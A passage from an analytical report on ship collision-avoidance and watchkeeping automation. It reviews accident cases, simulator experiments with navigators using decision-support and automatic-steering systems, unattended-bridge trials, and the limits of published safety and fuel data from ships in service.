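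What Motin believed is still in dispute. According to The Maritime Executive's *Manslaughter Conviction of Captain for Seafarer's Death in Stena Allision*, he denied sleeping or leaving the bridge, said he had first taken the tanker for a slow-moving ship, and argued that good visibility made a look-out unnecessary. His lawyer said he had tried and failed to take the ship off autopilot (Insurance Journal, 2026). The jury convicted him of manslaughter by gross negligence. The judge concluded that Motin had failed to identify the risk of collision, and rejected the alternative that he had seen it and recklessly carried on (Baker, 2026, *R v Vladimir Motin*, sentencing remarks). He sentenced Motin to six years in prison.

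Motin had switched off the watch alarm, and the judge found that he routinely sailed without it, knowing that this breached SOLAS. The judge did not find that the alarm would have prevented the collision. That caution is sensible, because the alarm might well have woken a sleeping watchkeeper but would not have made an inattentive one look at the radar.

A collision alarm with a 20-minute time limit would have sounded when Solong was more than five miles from the tanker, but a master who routinely sailed without one alarm might have turned off another. The case is a stronger reason to fit alarms that the crew cannot easily disable. *Human watchkeepers under microscope* (Bensalhia, 2025) reports that David McFarlane, a marine safety consultant, has proposed watch alarms that start automatically when a ship leaves port. He expects this change would need IMO's agreement and take four to ten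 years. A system that steered around the tanker without waiting for permission could have done more than an alarm, but it would have had to find a safe path among the other ships at anchor. Its unwanted turns on ordinary days would also count against it.

### Officers who were awake

Some recent collisions had causes other than sleep or distraction. On 24 October 2023 the cargo ship Verity and the bulk carrier Polesie collided in a traffic lane in the German Bight. Verity sank and five people died. Both watchkeepers had been willing to pass inappropriately close, and their avoiding action was neither decisive nor early enough, according to MAIB's *Collision between the bulk carrier Polesie and the general cargo ship Verity* (2026).

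Software that proposed an early, obvious turn would address this failing if the officers accepted the proposal. But if they consider half a mile enough, they can set the safe distance to half a mile, and the system will not prompt them to turn. Decision support helps most when an officer has missed another ship. It helps less when the officer has seen the ship and is comfortable with the risk, unless the owner controls the settings.

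The bridge team's habits can matter as much as its equipment. In 2022 the freight ferry Commodore Goodwill collided with the fishing boat L'Ecume II near Jersey, killing three fishers. According to *Tired Condor crew's attention was five times more likely to lapse* (Davies, 2026), investigators from the Bahamas, where the ferry was registered, blamed shift patterns that deprived the crew of sleep and a "normalised" culture of not integrating look-outs. A rating can satisfy the look-out rule by standing on the bridge but add little if the officers do not use his reports, as was also the case on Royal Majesty.

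MAIB's chief inspector says that serious collisions and groundings of merchant ships "show no sign of reducing" and indicate a need to "radically rethink" the role of human watchkeepers (quoted in IIMS's *UK MAIB Annual Report 2024 published*). The chief inspector adds that people make poor monitors and will find other things to do if they have too little to occupy them. Suppliers of detection software have welcomed these remarks as an argument for their products. The remarks could equally be an argument against such software, since it gives the officer more to monitor.

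### Does human error cause most accidents?

Proposals to automate ships often begin with the percentage of accidents attributed to human factors, to suggest that automation will remove most of these accidents. Chan and colleagues cite research that puts the figure at 85 per cent for accidents at sea, but Aylward advised treating such figures with caution.

The first difficulty is deciding what counts as human error. The Royal Majesty accident would be recorded as human error because the second officer ignored several warnings. But people also chose a warning that lasted one second, left the alarm switch unconnected, built two devices that misread each other's data and decided against the training course. If all of these count, nearly every accident is due to human error, and software will not eliminate it because people write the software. Counting only the last mistake on the bridge leaves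 out the faults that led the officer to make it.

A larger difficulty is that the percentage counts only failures. In an invented example, a fleet has 10,000 dangerous encounters a year. Its crews resolve 9,900 of them safely, and investigators attribute 85 of the remaining 100 to human error. If software replaced the crews and resolved 98 per cent of the encounters, there would be 200 accidents, twice as many as before, and no watchkeeper would be to blame for any of them. If it resolved 99.5 per cent, there would be 50. The 85 per cent figure is the same in both cases, so it cannot show whether the software would reduce accidents. That depends on how often the software fails in situations that crews now handle well, which accident statistics do not record.

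There are also many incidents that a collision-avoidance system cannot prevent. MAIB's figures for 2025 include 376 cases of damaged or lost equipment, 222 injuries and 81 losses of control, compared with 67 collisions, according to Nautilus Federation's *MAIB 2025 data shows persistent risk of accidents*. These counts do not measure importance, since a collision can be far more deadly than a broken winch. In Australia, AMSA lists both poor look-out and engine or gearing failures among the common contributing factors for 2025. Better bridge software might reduce poor look-out but would not prevent a gearbox failure. Uncrewed vessels can also collide. MAIB's *Interim report on the investigation of the collision* (2026) describes how an uncrewed survey craft sank after colliding with a crewed boat at an English wind farm in September 2025.

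### The voyages that nobody investigates

A case report on even a single well-documented accident is good evidence that a particular chain of events is possible. The Royal Majesty accident showed that two instruments can agree and both be wrong, and a designer who has read the report knows to ask where each one gets its data.

Accident reports alone are not enough to measure a risk. The watch alarm was off on both NCL Salten and Solong, but Solong's captain, Motin, habitually switched it off and apparently had no significant incident before the collision. To measure how much the alarm helps, researchers would also need to know how many ships sail with it off and arrive safely. Suppose that half of the ships that run aground with a sleeping officer had their alarms off. If only one ship in ten sails that way, those ships are nine times as likely as the rest to have such an accident. If half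 of all ships do, the risk is the same with the alarm on or off. The ninefold figure would also overstate the alarm's effect if crews that switch it off are careless in other ways.

Hindsight also biases accident investigations. After a ship runs aground, investigators search the hours before the grounding for departures from procedure and usually find some. They would probably find similar departures, such as a skipped cross-check or paperwork done on watch, on many ships that reached port that day.

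Investigators seldom record the errors that people caught. An officer who sees that two positions disagree, trusts the right one and alters course may leave no more than a pencil mark on a chart. Likewise, if a collision alarm makes a drowsy officer look up in time, nobody writes a report. Accident files omit an unknown number of both kinds of success, so counting accidents cannot establish whether the tools help on balance.

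## What simulator experiments with navigators found

A full-mission bridge simulator is a copy of a ship's bridge with working controls and a projected view of the sea. Researchers can use it to run the same encounter with and without a decision-support system. They can also record the runs that end well, which are missing from accident files, and make equipment fail without endangering anyone.

Few researchers have tested decision-support systems in simulators with trained navigators, and the samples are small, from four people to 60. The experiments provide fairly good evidence of what officers think of the tools and how they handle ordinary traffic with them, but much less evidence of whether ships pass each other more safely.

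### Advice to an officer who still steers

*Operationalizing COLREGs in SMART ship navigation* (Weber, Aylward and colleagues, 2022) describes the most detailed experiment on advice, which took place at Chalmers in late 2020. Nineteen Swedish navigators tried Advanced Intelligent Manoeuvring (AIM), a system from the Finnish equipment maker Wärtsilä that was not yet on sale. AIM proposes a change of course or speed, usually with one or two alternatives, and leaves the decision to the officer.

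Seven of the 19 participants were final-year students, and the rest included serving officers, pilots and instructors. They took part in groups, with a different participant steering each ship in the same waters. Each person went through three scenarios of about 25 minutes, some with AIM and some without, in good visibility with no wind or current. Before each run, they wrote down which ship they would act on, what they would do and what they expected the others to do. The researchers compared these plans with AIM's opening suggestions and with the tracks the ships followed.

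| Comparison | Cases |
|---|---|
| Participant planned to act on the same ship as AIM | 44 of 56 |
| Participant's plan resembled AIM's main suggestion | 40 of 55 |
| Participant steered at least roughly as planned | 51 of 58 |
| Participant foresaw, at least roughly, what another ship did | 67 of 109 |
| Participant with AIM probably followed its advice instead of the original plan | 11 of 29 |

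The second row overstates how closely people and software agreed. The participant's plan was virtually the same as AIM's in only 17 of the 40 cases. In the other 23, it was the same type of manoeuvre, but later and therefore larger. The researchers had set AIM to look up to 24 minutes ahead, whereas many participants preferred to wait and see how the encounter developed. A shorter setting would have made the plans more similar without improving AIM's advice.

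The last row comes closest to measuring reliance. In 11 of the 29 runs the researchers could classify, the participant departed from the written plan and did what AIM suggested. In 16 runs they found no influence, and two were unclear. Some of the 11 departures must have been adjustments rather than complete changes, because only seven of all 58 runs, with or without AIM, bore no resemblance to the plan.

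The figure of 11 is uncertain for two reasons. First, AIM often offered three suggestions, so a participant who changed plan for other reasons could easily end up doing one of them. The researchers reviewed video of doubtful cases, but it would have been better to count how often people without AIM changed their plans towards what it would have advised. Second, the written plan is an uncertain baseline. According to one passage of the report, the instructor switched AIM on after the participants had finished their plans, but another passage lists AIM among the sources they could use in making them. Anyone who saw the advice first may have written it into the plan, and comparing the plan with their later actions would then miss AIM's influence.

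The analyses measure AIM's influence by comparing plans, predictions and tracks with its suggestions, but even a perfect measure of influence would not show whether the advice was good. An officer who drops a poor plan for a good suggestion counts the same as one who drops a good plan for a poor suggestion. The analyses also don't compare passing distances with and without AIM.

### Two copies of the same adviser

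In one scenario, AIM gave two ships advice that was sensible for each but bad for both. Ship Alpha was overtaking ship Charlie, with land to starboard, while ship Bravo approached from ahead, 12 miles away. On Alpha's bridge, AIM treated Charlie as the main concern and suggested a turn to port. On Bravo's bridge, it identified a head-on encounter with Alpha and suggested a turn to starboard, as Rule 14 requires. Because the ships were facing each other, both turns led towards the same side. If both officers had accepted the advice, the head-on encounter would have become a crossing one.

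The two copies of the program had the same limits for CPA and TCPA. Their advice conflicted because each calculated it as if the other ships would keep their course and speed. Fitting every ship with the same program would not by itself coordinate their movements.

Weber and colleagues do not consider the port turn plainly wrong. It is debatable whether the COLREGs apply yet at 12 miles, and turning away from land can be good seamanship. But only one participant had thought of it. Judging by the tracks, most expected Bravo to see that the other two ships had land beside them and to turn far enough to starboard to leave Alpha room to overtake on Charlie's port side. The researchers point out that this may itself breach the rules. The participants relied on an unwritten assumption about what a considerate navigator would do, which a programmer could not simply copy from the rule book.

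Navigators also make wrong assumptions, and they mispredicted what another ship would do in 42 of 109 cases. These errors seldom upset their own plans, partly because a small correction was usually enough. Still, because navigators make such errors, a decision-support system should not be judged against an officer who always predicts correctly what other ships will do.

### What the navigators thought of it

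*Navigators' views of a collision avoidance decision support system for maritime navigation* (Aylward, Weber and colleagues, 2022) analyses the group interviews from the same experiment. The participants liked AIM, and their favourite feature was "play ahead", which showed how the traffic would develop if the officer took a suggestion and the other ships carried on as before. Several participants compared it to an advanced version of the trial manoeuvre on an ordinary radar. Almost everyone found the system easy to use, which they regarded as unusual for bridge equipment.

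The navigators also described the decision-support system as blunt. It accounted for each ship's relation to their own ship, but not for the other ships' relations to one another. The navigators agreed unanimously that it had no seamanship.

Participants' first impressions of AIM strongly affected how they judged it. Those whose own plans clashed with an early suggestion tended to dismiss the system, sometimes as dangerous, while those whose plans matched the early suggestions were more tolerant of strange ones later. One participant said a match "felt good, I had my 'buddy' here". It is understandable to judge a colleague this way, but it works poorly for software, because success in an easy encounter is weak evidence of how the system will handle a hard one. An officer who has just joined a ship might decide how far to trust the system based on whichever encounters happened to come first.

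Even a technically correct suggestion can mislead. When a ship only had to hold its course, AIM still displayed a manoeuvre, which confused some participants. It suggested holding course and speed for at least 15 minutes and turning only if the other ships had not kept clear. Some participants also mistook a 360-degree turn for an ordinary option because nothing on the screen labelled it as an emergency manoeuvre.

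The volunteers may have been more inclined than most crews to approve of the tool. Before the experiment, 15 of the 19 were positive or very positive about receiving decision support, and four were neutral. All were men trained in Sweden. The traffic was routine, so their approval shows that they liked the tool in ordinary conditions, but not how they would cope if it missed a vessel.

In an earlier experiment, which Aylward describes in the thesis cited above, navigators generally trusted the ship-to-ship route exchange but breached the COLREGs more often with it than without it. This may be because a route on the screen looks like an agreement, so an officer plans around it and gives less weight to who must legally give way. But the other ship has not agreed to follow that route and may change it.

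Several participants in the AIM experiment still wanted route exchange added to the adviser, so that it would not have to assume every ship goes straight. The idea is reasonable, but Aylward and colleagues warn that it could complicate simple encounters that the COLREGs already resolve. Given the earlier result, anyone who combines route exchange with the adviser should count rule breaches as well as ask officers whether they like the display.

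### Supervising a system that steers

A navigator's task changes when the ship will turn automatically unless somebody stops it. Norwegian researchers tested this with seven second-year deck officers in a full-mission simulator. Each officer completed eight scenarios in random order, for a total of 56 runs. The scenarios came from real traffic in Storfjorden, a fjord where ferries cross the path of passing ships. The officer's ship was an 80-metre container vessel.

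The officer was away from the bridge at the start of each run. A notification then called the officer in, and a chart showed the original route and the manoeuvre the system intended to make. The manoeuvre began one to two minutes after the notification. It was sound in some scenarios and dangerous or clearly inferior in others. The researchers had drawn all the manoeuvres by hand, which let them give every officer the same good and bad proposals. Three independent experts had judged whether each manoeuvre called for intervention.

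The officers intervened in 28 runs, the same number that required intervention, but not always in the right ones. They did well in simple encounters, where a turn to starboard for a single crossing ship needs no explanation, and worse in complicated ones. All seven officers correctly took over in one scenario, but in another, five of them took over when the system's plan was fine.

Two of those five then caused a close encounter themselves, so their intervention was worse than doing nothing. In interviews afterwards, both believed that they had understood the situation and acted properly.

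The officers also differed widely in how readily they intervened. One did so in seven of the eight scenarios and another in only two. The quickest intervention came after 15 seconds, which left little time to study the traffic. Several officers agreed with the proposed manoeuvre but took over to carry it out sooner, so not every unnecessary intervention reflected distrust. A button to approve the manoeuvre immediately would have let these officers act without taking over, and the researchers could have counted real disagreements more accurately.

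Bad proposals were far more common in the experiment than any shipowner would accept at sea, which affects how to interpret the results. In a hypothetical example, a system makes 10,000 proposals, and 1 in 100 is bad. The officer stops 80 per cent of the bad proposals and needlessly overrides 20 per cent of the good ones.

| | Officer intervenes | Officer lets the system act |
|---|---|---|
| 100 bad proposals | 80 | 20 |
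| 9,900 good proposals | 1,980 | 7,920 |

The officer prevents 80 bad manoeuvres but also intervenes unnecessarily 1,980 times. If just over 4 per cent of those interventions lead to danger, the officer creates as many dangerous encounters as he or she prevents. An officer who learns that the system is nearly always right will probably make fewer unnecessary interventions, but may also let more of the 100 bad proposals through, as the theory of complacency predicts. An experiment in which half the runs need intervention cannot show how these two effects balance.

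The time limit makes the test severe, and the method leaves out scenarios on which the experts disagree, though real traffic includes many of them. The officers had also never used the system before, and their judgement might improve with practice.

### Showing what the system has seen and why it chose

One possible remedy for supervisors who struggle to judge a manoeuvre is to show them more of the reasoning behind it. Researchers distinguish transparency, which means displaying what the system has detected and is doing, from explainability, which means giving the reasons for its choice.

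The human-factors researcher Koen van de Merwe and colleagues proposed a way to make collision-avoidance systems transparent. They split the task into stages much like those of Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, with a layer of information for each. One layer might show which vessels the system has detected, and another which of them it classifies as threats. Their 2022 review of experiments, which Aylward and colleagues cite, found that transparency appeared to benefit performance, situation awareness and mental workload when a system makes proposals to a person.

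Jose and colleagues based the display described earlier on these layers and added their explanations to it. Four officers tried it in sessions of 30 to 45 minutes, each judging two encounters with one other ship and two with several. They found the explanations most valuable when several ships were involved, which is also when an officer has the least time to read. Because the explanations add to the workload, Jose and colleagues suggest showing them on demand or only in certain situations. That seems right for routine traffic, but an officer who does not suspect a problem may never ask for an explanation.

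Showing only the criterion on which the proposal improves most can hide the proposal's disadvantages, even though the officers approved of this approach. Suppose that a turn to starboard gives more room than slowing down but takes the ship much further off its route. The officer reads about the extra room and not about the detour. Every comparison therefore favours accepting the proposal, but an officer deciding whether to intervene needs the best argument against it at least as much as the best argument for it.

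The explanation also depends entirely on the data the system has. On a real ship, the system might miss a fishing boat and still give an accurate explanation that its proposed course gives the widest berth to all the ships it has detected. A fluent explanation could make the officer less likely to look for a vessel the system missed.

A plain list or chart of detected vessels protects better against this, because the officer can compare it with the view from the window. In Storfjorden, the officers saw only the planned track. The researchers proposed testing this directly with runs in which the system misses a vessel, and only half of the runs display which vessels it is taking into account. The result would be more useful to a designer than another survey of whether officers find explanations helpful.

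Surveys that ask officers how well they understand a system may be unreliable. The Storfjorden researchers asked the seven officers how well they had understood the system's reasoning, and the answers had no clear relation to how often the officers intervened or were right. Seven people are too few to rule out a connection, but the result agrees with Endsley's finding that people judge their own awareness badly.

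### A slow fault on a quiet watch

The officers in Storfjorden knew when to pay attention because the system alerted them. Researchers at Newcastle University ran experiments to examine what happens when the system gives no alert. The largest, reported in *Investigating the Impact of Seafarer Training in the Autonomous Shipping Era* (2025), involved 30 qualified officers and 30 cadets with at least a year at sea.

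Each navigator kept watch alone for 30 minutes on a ship under autopilot, with a workbook to fill in, as officers often have paperwork on a real watch. After twelve and a half minutes, the gyrocompass that guided the autopilot began to drift. The ship swung to port by one degree a minute while the faulty compass kept showing the intended heading of 270 degrees. A second gyrocompass and the ECDIS showed the actual heading. An alarm sounded twelve and a half minutes later, when the ship had strayed too far from its planned line. At 15 knots, the ship would be about a third of a mile off the line by then.

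Only 18 of the 60 participants noticed the fault. Nine did so before the alarm, the fastest after almost seven minutes. Of the 51 who had not noticed when the alarm sounded, nine reacted in the five minutes that remained. Unrelated alarms had been sounding every five minutes for realism, so participants may have learned within half an hour to ignore alarms, much as the engineers in the alarm study had learned over years.

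Navigators also had to respond to the fault after noticing it. Eight people switched the autopilot to the working compass, and three completed the full procedure for diagnosing it.

The experiment resembled the Royal Majesty accident, with a slow drift, a screen that looked normal and a correct reading nearby. It shows that a person on the bridge is weak protection against a gradual fault, even when the evidence is a few steps away. It doesn't show that automation made the participants perform worse, because nobody steered by hand for comparison.

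The experiment's main purpose was to compare two kinds of training. Just before the watch, half of the participants saw a five-minute video about situation awareness, automation bias and complacency. The other half saw a technical video about autopilots, ECDIS and radar. The fault was noticed by 15 of the 30 participants in the first group and three of the 30 in the second. A difference this large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

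That seems to contradict Parasuraman and Manzey, who concluded that training does not prevent automation bias. But the video about the failings of automation may have worked as a hint, because people who watch it just before a simulator test have good reason to expect a failure. There was also no group without a video, so the technical video might have distracted people by directing their attention to how well the equipment works. The researchers recommend repeating the test an hour, a day and a week after the training. If the effect lasts a week, the training would be one of the cheapest safety measures in shipping. If it lasts only an hour, owners could still show a short reminder before each watch, though crews would soon stop paying attention to it.

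After the watch, participants answered questions about their own ship, the traffic and the alarms, which gave a situation awareness score out of nine. Those who had missed the fault scored slightly higher than those who had noticed it, though the difference could be chance. The two groups also reported much the same workload. A person can evidently have a normal score on both measures while the ship is going the wrong way, which matters for how to read other experiments.

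### Taking over an empty bridge

On a periodically unattended bridge, the officer would rest or do other work while the ship crossed open water, and the system would alert the officer when conditions changed. Until then, nobody would be on the bridge to notice a drifting compass. *Sailing into the future with periodically unmanned bridges* (Kaarstad, Holte and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the first experiments on this arrangement, which the industry calls B0 or "bridge zero".

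Eight experienced navigators completed four operational scenarios in a full-mission simulator. The researchers compared a bridge that was always staffed with one that could be left empty under conditions such as open sea, clear weather and no technical defects. They measured the navigators' performance, workload and situation awareness, and interviewed them afterwards.

Results on all three measures were broadly similar in the two conditions. If anything, the navigators were slightly better at foreseeing what would happen next when the bridge had been unattended, though the researchers call this finding tentative. It conflicts with the theory that people who have been out of the loop understand the situation less well. If the finding holds up, one possible explanation is that officers called to the bridge arrive with a definite question and look ahead to answer it, while an officer who has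 been there for hours updates a familiar picture more casually. The difference could also be due to chance, since the study had only eight participants.

In the interviews, the navigators saw both opportunities and problems in the concept. They worried about how far to trust the automation, whether it would detect its own failures, and how quickly they could get back into the situation after an alarm. They also thought the concept might require new training, different displays and better decision support. These concerns are consistent with the other experiments, in which the Newcastle participants failed to detect a fault from a few steps away and the officers in Storfjorden became unreliable when they had a minute or two to understand complicated traffic.

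Kaarstad and colleagues conclude that an unattended bridge may be feasible within a narrow operational envelope, provided that designers take care over alarms, training and the division of work between officer and system. The experiment is a convincing reason to continue the research but weak evidence that the arrangement is safe, because a "broadly similar" result means little with only eight navigators. Even if all eight had handled a dangerous call-out successfully, the true failure rate could still be as high as 31 per cent, since at that rate eight successes in a row would happen about one time in 20.

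The scores for workload and awareness may also be too coarse to reveal a problem, as they were in the Newcastle experiment.

How early the system calls an officer will probably determine whether the officer can take over safely. If the officer needs five minutes to reach the bridge, five more to adapt to the dark and understand the traffic, and ten for an unhurried manoeuvre, the system must call 20 minutes before the closest point of approach.

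For two ships approaching head-on at 15 knots each, that means a call at ten miles, which is realistic for a large ship with a working AIS transmitter. For a stationary fishing boat, it means five miles. If the boat has no AIS and the radar first detects it at three miles, the officer has 12 minutes, and ten of them pass before he or she understands the situation. The system would have to turn or slow the ship by itself while the officer was still on the way. It would then no longer be supporting the officer's decision, even with a delay, and safety would depend mainly on how good the system's first move was.

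Calling the officer earlier also means that some calls will be for encounters that would have resolved themselves. The further ahead the system tries to predict traffic, the more often it will be wrong, because other ships have more time to change course. On the ships with unattended engine rooms described earlier, alarms interrupted most nights, so owners should not assume that an officer on call will sleep well.

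The effects of sleep are the hardest part of an unattended bridge to study in a simulator. The main promised benefit is that officers will be better rested, but that would take weeks at sea to appear. The most obvious danger is an officer who has just woken from deep sleep. A daytime session with alert volunteers who expect something to happen can't reproduce either condition.

While these questions remain open, the Dutch maritime research institute MARIN is coordinating a joint industry project on whether periodically unattended navigation spaces can improve safety, efficiency and watchkeepers' working lives. The project began in April 2026 with an analysis of bridge tasks, according to SWZ Maritime's *ALERT JIP researches unattended navigation spaces* (2026).

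Avikus is studying a "conditional unmanned bridge" for low-risk stretches of open ocean with its parent company's shipyard, the shipowner Polaris Shipping and ABS. The Maritime Executive's *Polaris Evaluates "Unmanned Bridge" for Open-Ocean Navigation* reports that Avikus's co-chief executive expects this to be the first form of autonomous shipping to reach the market under the MASS Code. Avikus has a commercial interest in that forecast. If it is correct, ships may start to sail with empty bridges based on very few experiments with people.

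### What a better experiment would need

None of these experiments tested whether officers using the system overlook hazards it has missed more often than officers who never had it. That requires several groups of officers who all face the same hidden hazard, such as an unlit wooden boat ahead that no sensor has picked up.

| Group | What the officer has | What the system does about the boat |
|---|---|---|
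| No system | Ordinary radar, AIS and ECDIS | Nothing |
| Better information | A merged display of all detected vessels | Leaves the boat off the display |
| Advice | The same display and proposed manoeuvres | Proposes a course that passes too close |
| Automatic steering | The same display, with a chance to intervene | Steers that course unless stopped |

Comparing the first two groups would show the effect of relying on a display, and the other two would show whether advice and automatic steering make that effect worse. The meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues suggests a marked drop when a system starts to choose actions, but this is based on very little evidence.

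The officers would have to trust the system before it failed. A four-hour session is too short to build that trust, especially when it includes an introduction to the equipment. Researchers would do better to recruit officers who have used such a system at sea for months and test them ashore. Failing that, they could give officers several days of uneventful watches in which the system is always right. Each officer could face only one hidden failure, because officers stop trusting a simulator once it has surprised them.

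This means the experiment needs many officers. Suppose that officers without the system fail to notice the boat 10 per cent of the time, and officers with it fail 30 per cent of the time. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference by the usual statistical standard, the researchers would need about 60 officers in each group, or 240 for all four. If the true figures are 10 and 20 per cent, they would need about 200 in each group. An experiment with seven or eight people can detect only a very large effect, so finding none does not show that the system is harmless.

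The researchers should also record what people do more than what they say. The most useful measures are when the officer first looks at the boat, when he or she acts, and how close the ships pass. Eye tracking can show when the officer first looks, but the Newcastle team had only cameras and microphones and named the lack of eye tracking as a limitation. *Navigator Responses to Safety Challenges in Autonomous Maritime Systems* describes sessions in which seven experienced navigators met a vessel that behaved abnormally. The sessions combined eye tracking with simulator records, workload ratings and interviews. The same equipment would suit a hidden-failure test.

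To test an unattended bridge, an experiment should have some officers sleep in a cabin next to the simulator and wake to a call at an hour they do not know in advance. It should compare them with officers who have kept an ordinary night watch until the same moment, because a comparison with well-rested officers would be unfair.

Most of these experiments also test people one at a time, although a night watch normally has two, an officer and a look-out. The look-out might catch what the officer misses, or might assume that the system has already reported it. In *Digital technologies can modify the decision making process on ship bridges*, Martelli, Longo and colleagues describe evaluating the effect of new technology on a bridge team as a challenge. Testing pairs also roughly doubles the number of people an experiment needs.

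Even then, participants would know they were being watched. People tend to be more alert in a simulator than on the fortieth quiet night of a voyage, and the Newcastle researchers expect fewer officers to notice such a fault at sea than in their experiment. Simulator results are therefore more likely to understate complacency than to exaggerate it. Comparisons between groups should be less distorted, as long as being watched affects all the groups about equally.

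Samples of this size are large for a single university but small for the industry. Officers already take compulsory simulator courses, and a training centre could add one hidden failure to an existing exercise. If 12 centres each tested 20 officers with the same scenario and pooled the results, they would have a sample of 240.

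## What data from ships in service show

Unlike simulators, ships in service let researchers study months of ordinary watches kept by officers who are used to the equipment. More than a hundred large merchant ships now carry software that detects other vessels or steers around them, but the ships' operators and the software's makers have mostly published fuel savings and hours of use. No one seems to have published a comparison of collisions, or even close encounters, on ships with such a system and on similar ships without one.

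### Seaspan's hundred ships

The largest reported rollout of a watchkeeping aid is at Seaspan, a container-ship owner that uses Orca AI's camera system to detect and track vessels. Torsten Pedersen, who now runs ship management for vessels owned by the French line CMA CGM, expanded the Israeli company's system at Seaspan from small trials to about 100 ships. The Maritime Executive's *AI Navigation's Advocates Put a Premium on Human Skill* describes what the team did with the recordings.

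Pedersen's team focused on arrivals and departures, when mistakes have the most serious consequences. They analysed how each captain manoeuvred, gave the captains feedback and recognised those who did exceptionally well. Some of the risky patterns came from harbour pilots' decisions, and Seaspan could use the recordings as evidence when discussing these with the pilots.

The Maritime Executive reports "immediate safety improvements" but gives no measure, period or comparison. Pedersen has used the system across a large fleet, so the endorsement carries more weight than sales material, but Pedersen also led the rollout. The reported improvement also followed coaching, so an owner might get much of the same benefit by studying recorded tracks ashore, without giving the officer extra alerts.

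Chance can produce an immediate improvement too. Suppose 100 equally good captains each average ten close encounters a quarter. By chance alone, about eight of them will have 15 or more in any quarter. If managers coach those eight, their average will probably fall back to about ten in the next quarter, even if the coaching has no effect.

Pedersen does not present the system as a replacement for good officers, and says that owners who hire people "happy with just being on board" will gain nothing from it. CMA CGM is exploring an "assisted" container ship with the classification society Bureau Veritas and a Chinese design institute, according to Maritime Logistics Professional's *Bureau Veritas, CMA CGM, SDARI to Explore Assisted Container Vessel Concept* (2026). The project is still at the concept stage.

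### Figures from Avikus and Japan

Avikus and Japan's automated-navigation programme, MEGURI2040, have published more numbers than Seaspan, but few of them concern safety.

| Ships | Period | Published result | Comparison | Who supplied it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 100 Seaspan ships | Not stated | Safety improvements, no figure | Not stated | Pedersen, the manager in charge |
| Prism Courage, a gas carrier | One 33-day voyage, 2022 | About 100 avoidance manoeuvres | None | Avikus |
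| Suzaku, a small container ship | 40 hours, 2022 | 107 avoidance manoeuvres on the outbound leg, system active 99% of the time | None | The project's partners |
| Hokuren Maru No. 2, a vehicle and trailer ship | Three voyages from October 2023 | System running about 96% of the time in its set sea area | None | K Line, the operator |
| One ore carrier | Several Singapore–Brazil voyages, reported in 2024 | Up to 15% less fuel | Not stated | Avikus |
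| Ships of the South Korean line HMM | Not stated, reported in 2025 | 4 to 5% less fuel | Not stated | Avikus's chief executive |

The number of avoidance manoeuvres is a poor measure of safety because it depends mainly on the traffic and the system's settings. Prism Courage covered about half of its 10,800-mile voyage from Texas to South Korea under Avikus's system, gCaptain reported. Popular Science's *A giant Hyundai cargo ship’s long haul in the Pacific* notes that Avikus did not specify which half, and supposes that it was mostly open ocean. The article also counts the manoeuvres as about 100 "potential collisions". Ocean crossings rarely end in collision, so an officer would have steered clear of nearly all those ships as well. Setting a wider safe distance would have raised the count without making the voyage any safer.

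Suzaku made slightly more avoidance manoeuvres on one leg of a 790-kilometre trial, because it was in some of the busiest water in Japan. The programme director suggested it had avoided 400 to 500 ships in all, according to Marine Link's *Autonomous Containership Trialed in Japan* (2022). This is presumably an estimate, given how wide the range is.

The percentages of running time are no easier to interpret. The Nippon Foundation, the charity that funds most of the programme, published K Line's figure of 96 per cent in *Japan Takes Essential Step in Second Stage of “MEGURI 2040” Project* (2024). The figure covers only the waters where the designers meant the system to work. The system was off there for the equivalent of 58 minutes a day, which matters little on an empty sea but a great deal in fog among fishing boats. The ship's route has both, according to the foundation's *Japanese Consortia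 Start Commercial Service of Two Fully Autonomous Ships* (2026). The percentage also includes any time when the system was running but wrong.

By the end of March 2026, four Japanese ships had passed government inspection as autonomous vessels, according to The Nippon Foundation's *World’s 1st Simultaneous Monitoring and Support for Multiple Autonomous Vessels* (2026). They are a passenger ferry, two container ships and Hokuren Maru No. 2. The Japanese science agency JST reported that the ferry's operator would use the autonomous functions fully once its crew knew the system better. A ship may therefore have the system installed for a year but use it for far less time.

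The system will also be used during the easier hours. Satoru Kuwahara, who directs the consortium, says in an interview in NYK's *MEGURI2040 Fully Autonomous Ship Program Solving Social Issues by Developing World-leading Technologies* (2026) that the design lets people step in when traffic is dense or the system becomes less stable. As with unattended engine rooms, this will make the system's record look better than it should, even if the crew are the better navigators.

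Kuwahara hopes the system can replace one of the two people on each watch of a typical coastal ship, which would reduce its watchkeepers from six to three. But K Line's crew kept their normal watch throughout the 2023 voyages, so those results cannot show that a smaller watch would be enough.

Japan's transport ministry plans to analyse data from the four ships as it prepares for full commercial use by around 2030. That analysis would at least come from somebody other than the maker or operator, although the ministry's top official has said he has high expectations of the technology. No insurer or accident investigator appears to have published a comparison of ships with and without these systems yet. Insurers are well placed to make one, since they hold claims from both groups and lose money if they misjudge the risk.

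### Why there is better evidence on fuel

Two classification societies have certified Avikus's methods for calculating fuel savings. ABS did so in October 2025, for a method that uses performance data from ships with HiNAS Control. Its certificate covers the method, but the figure of 4 to 5 per cent comes from Avikus's chief executive. The Korean Register certified the method behind the earlier figure of 15 per cent, according to Marine Link's *Fuel Savings of Autonomous Navigation System Verified* (2024).

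The ore carrier's fuel use fell by "as much as" 15 per cent, but Avikus expected carbon emissions to fall by only 10 per cent. Burning 15 per cent less of the same fuel would cut carbon dioxide by 15 per cent, so the first figure may come from the best voyage and the second may be closer to the average. Marine Link's *MoU Signed to Verify Emissions Reduction Through AI-Based Voyage Optimization* (2026), which describes a new project to verify savings on a ship of the Taiwanese line Evergreen, notes that savings also depend on the weather, the state of the ship and the demands of each voyage.

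Accident risk depends on all those things too, but it is far harder to measure. A ship burns fuel every hour, so a 5 per cent saving can show up within months, and the owner can check the seller's claim against the fuel bill. There is no similar record of the collisions a system has prevented. Avikus (2026) said that HiNAS Control prevents accidents, but gave no figure for this, when it announced a contract for 40 HMM ships that took its total past 100 large ships.

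Fuel savings cannot be used to measure safety, because a planner that heavily penalizes detours and changes of speed saves fuel but may also pass other ships more closely.

### How many ship-years it would take

A ship-year is one ship in service for one year. If collisions happen independently at an average rate of r per ship-year, the chance of having none in n ship-years is:

chance of no collision = e^(−r × n)

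The usual 95 per cent upper bound after a clean record is the rate that would give only a 5 per cent chance of such a record. Setting the formula to 0.05 gives r × n ≈ 3, so the bound is about 3/n.

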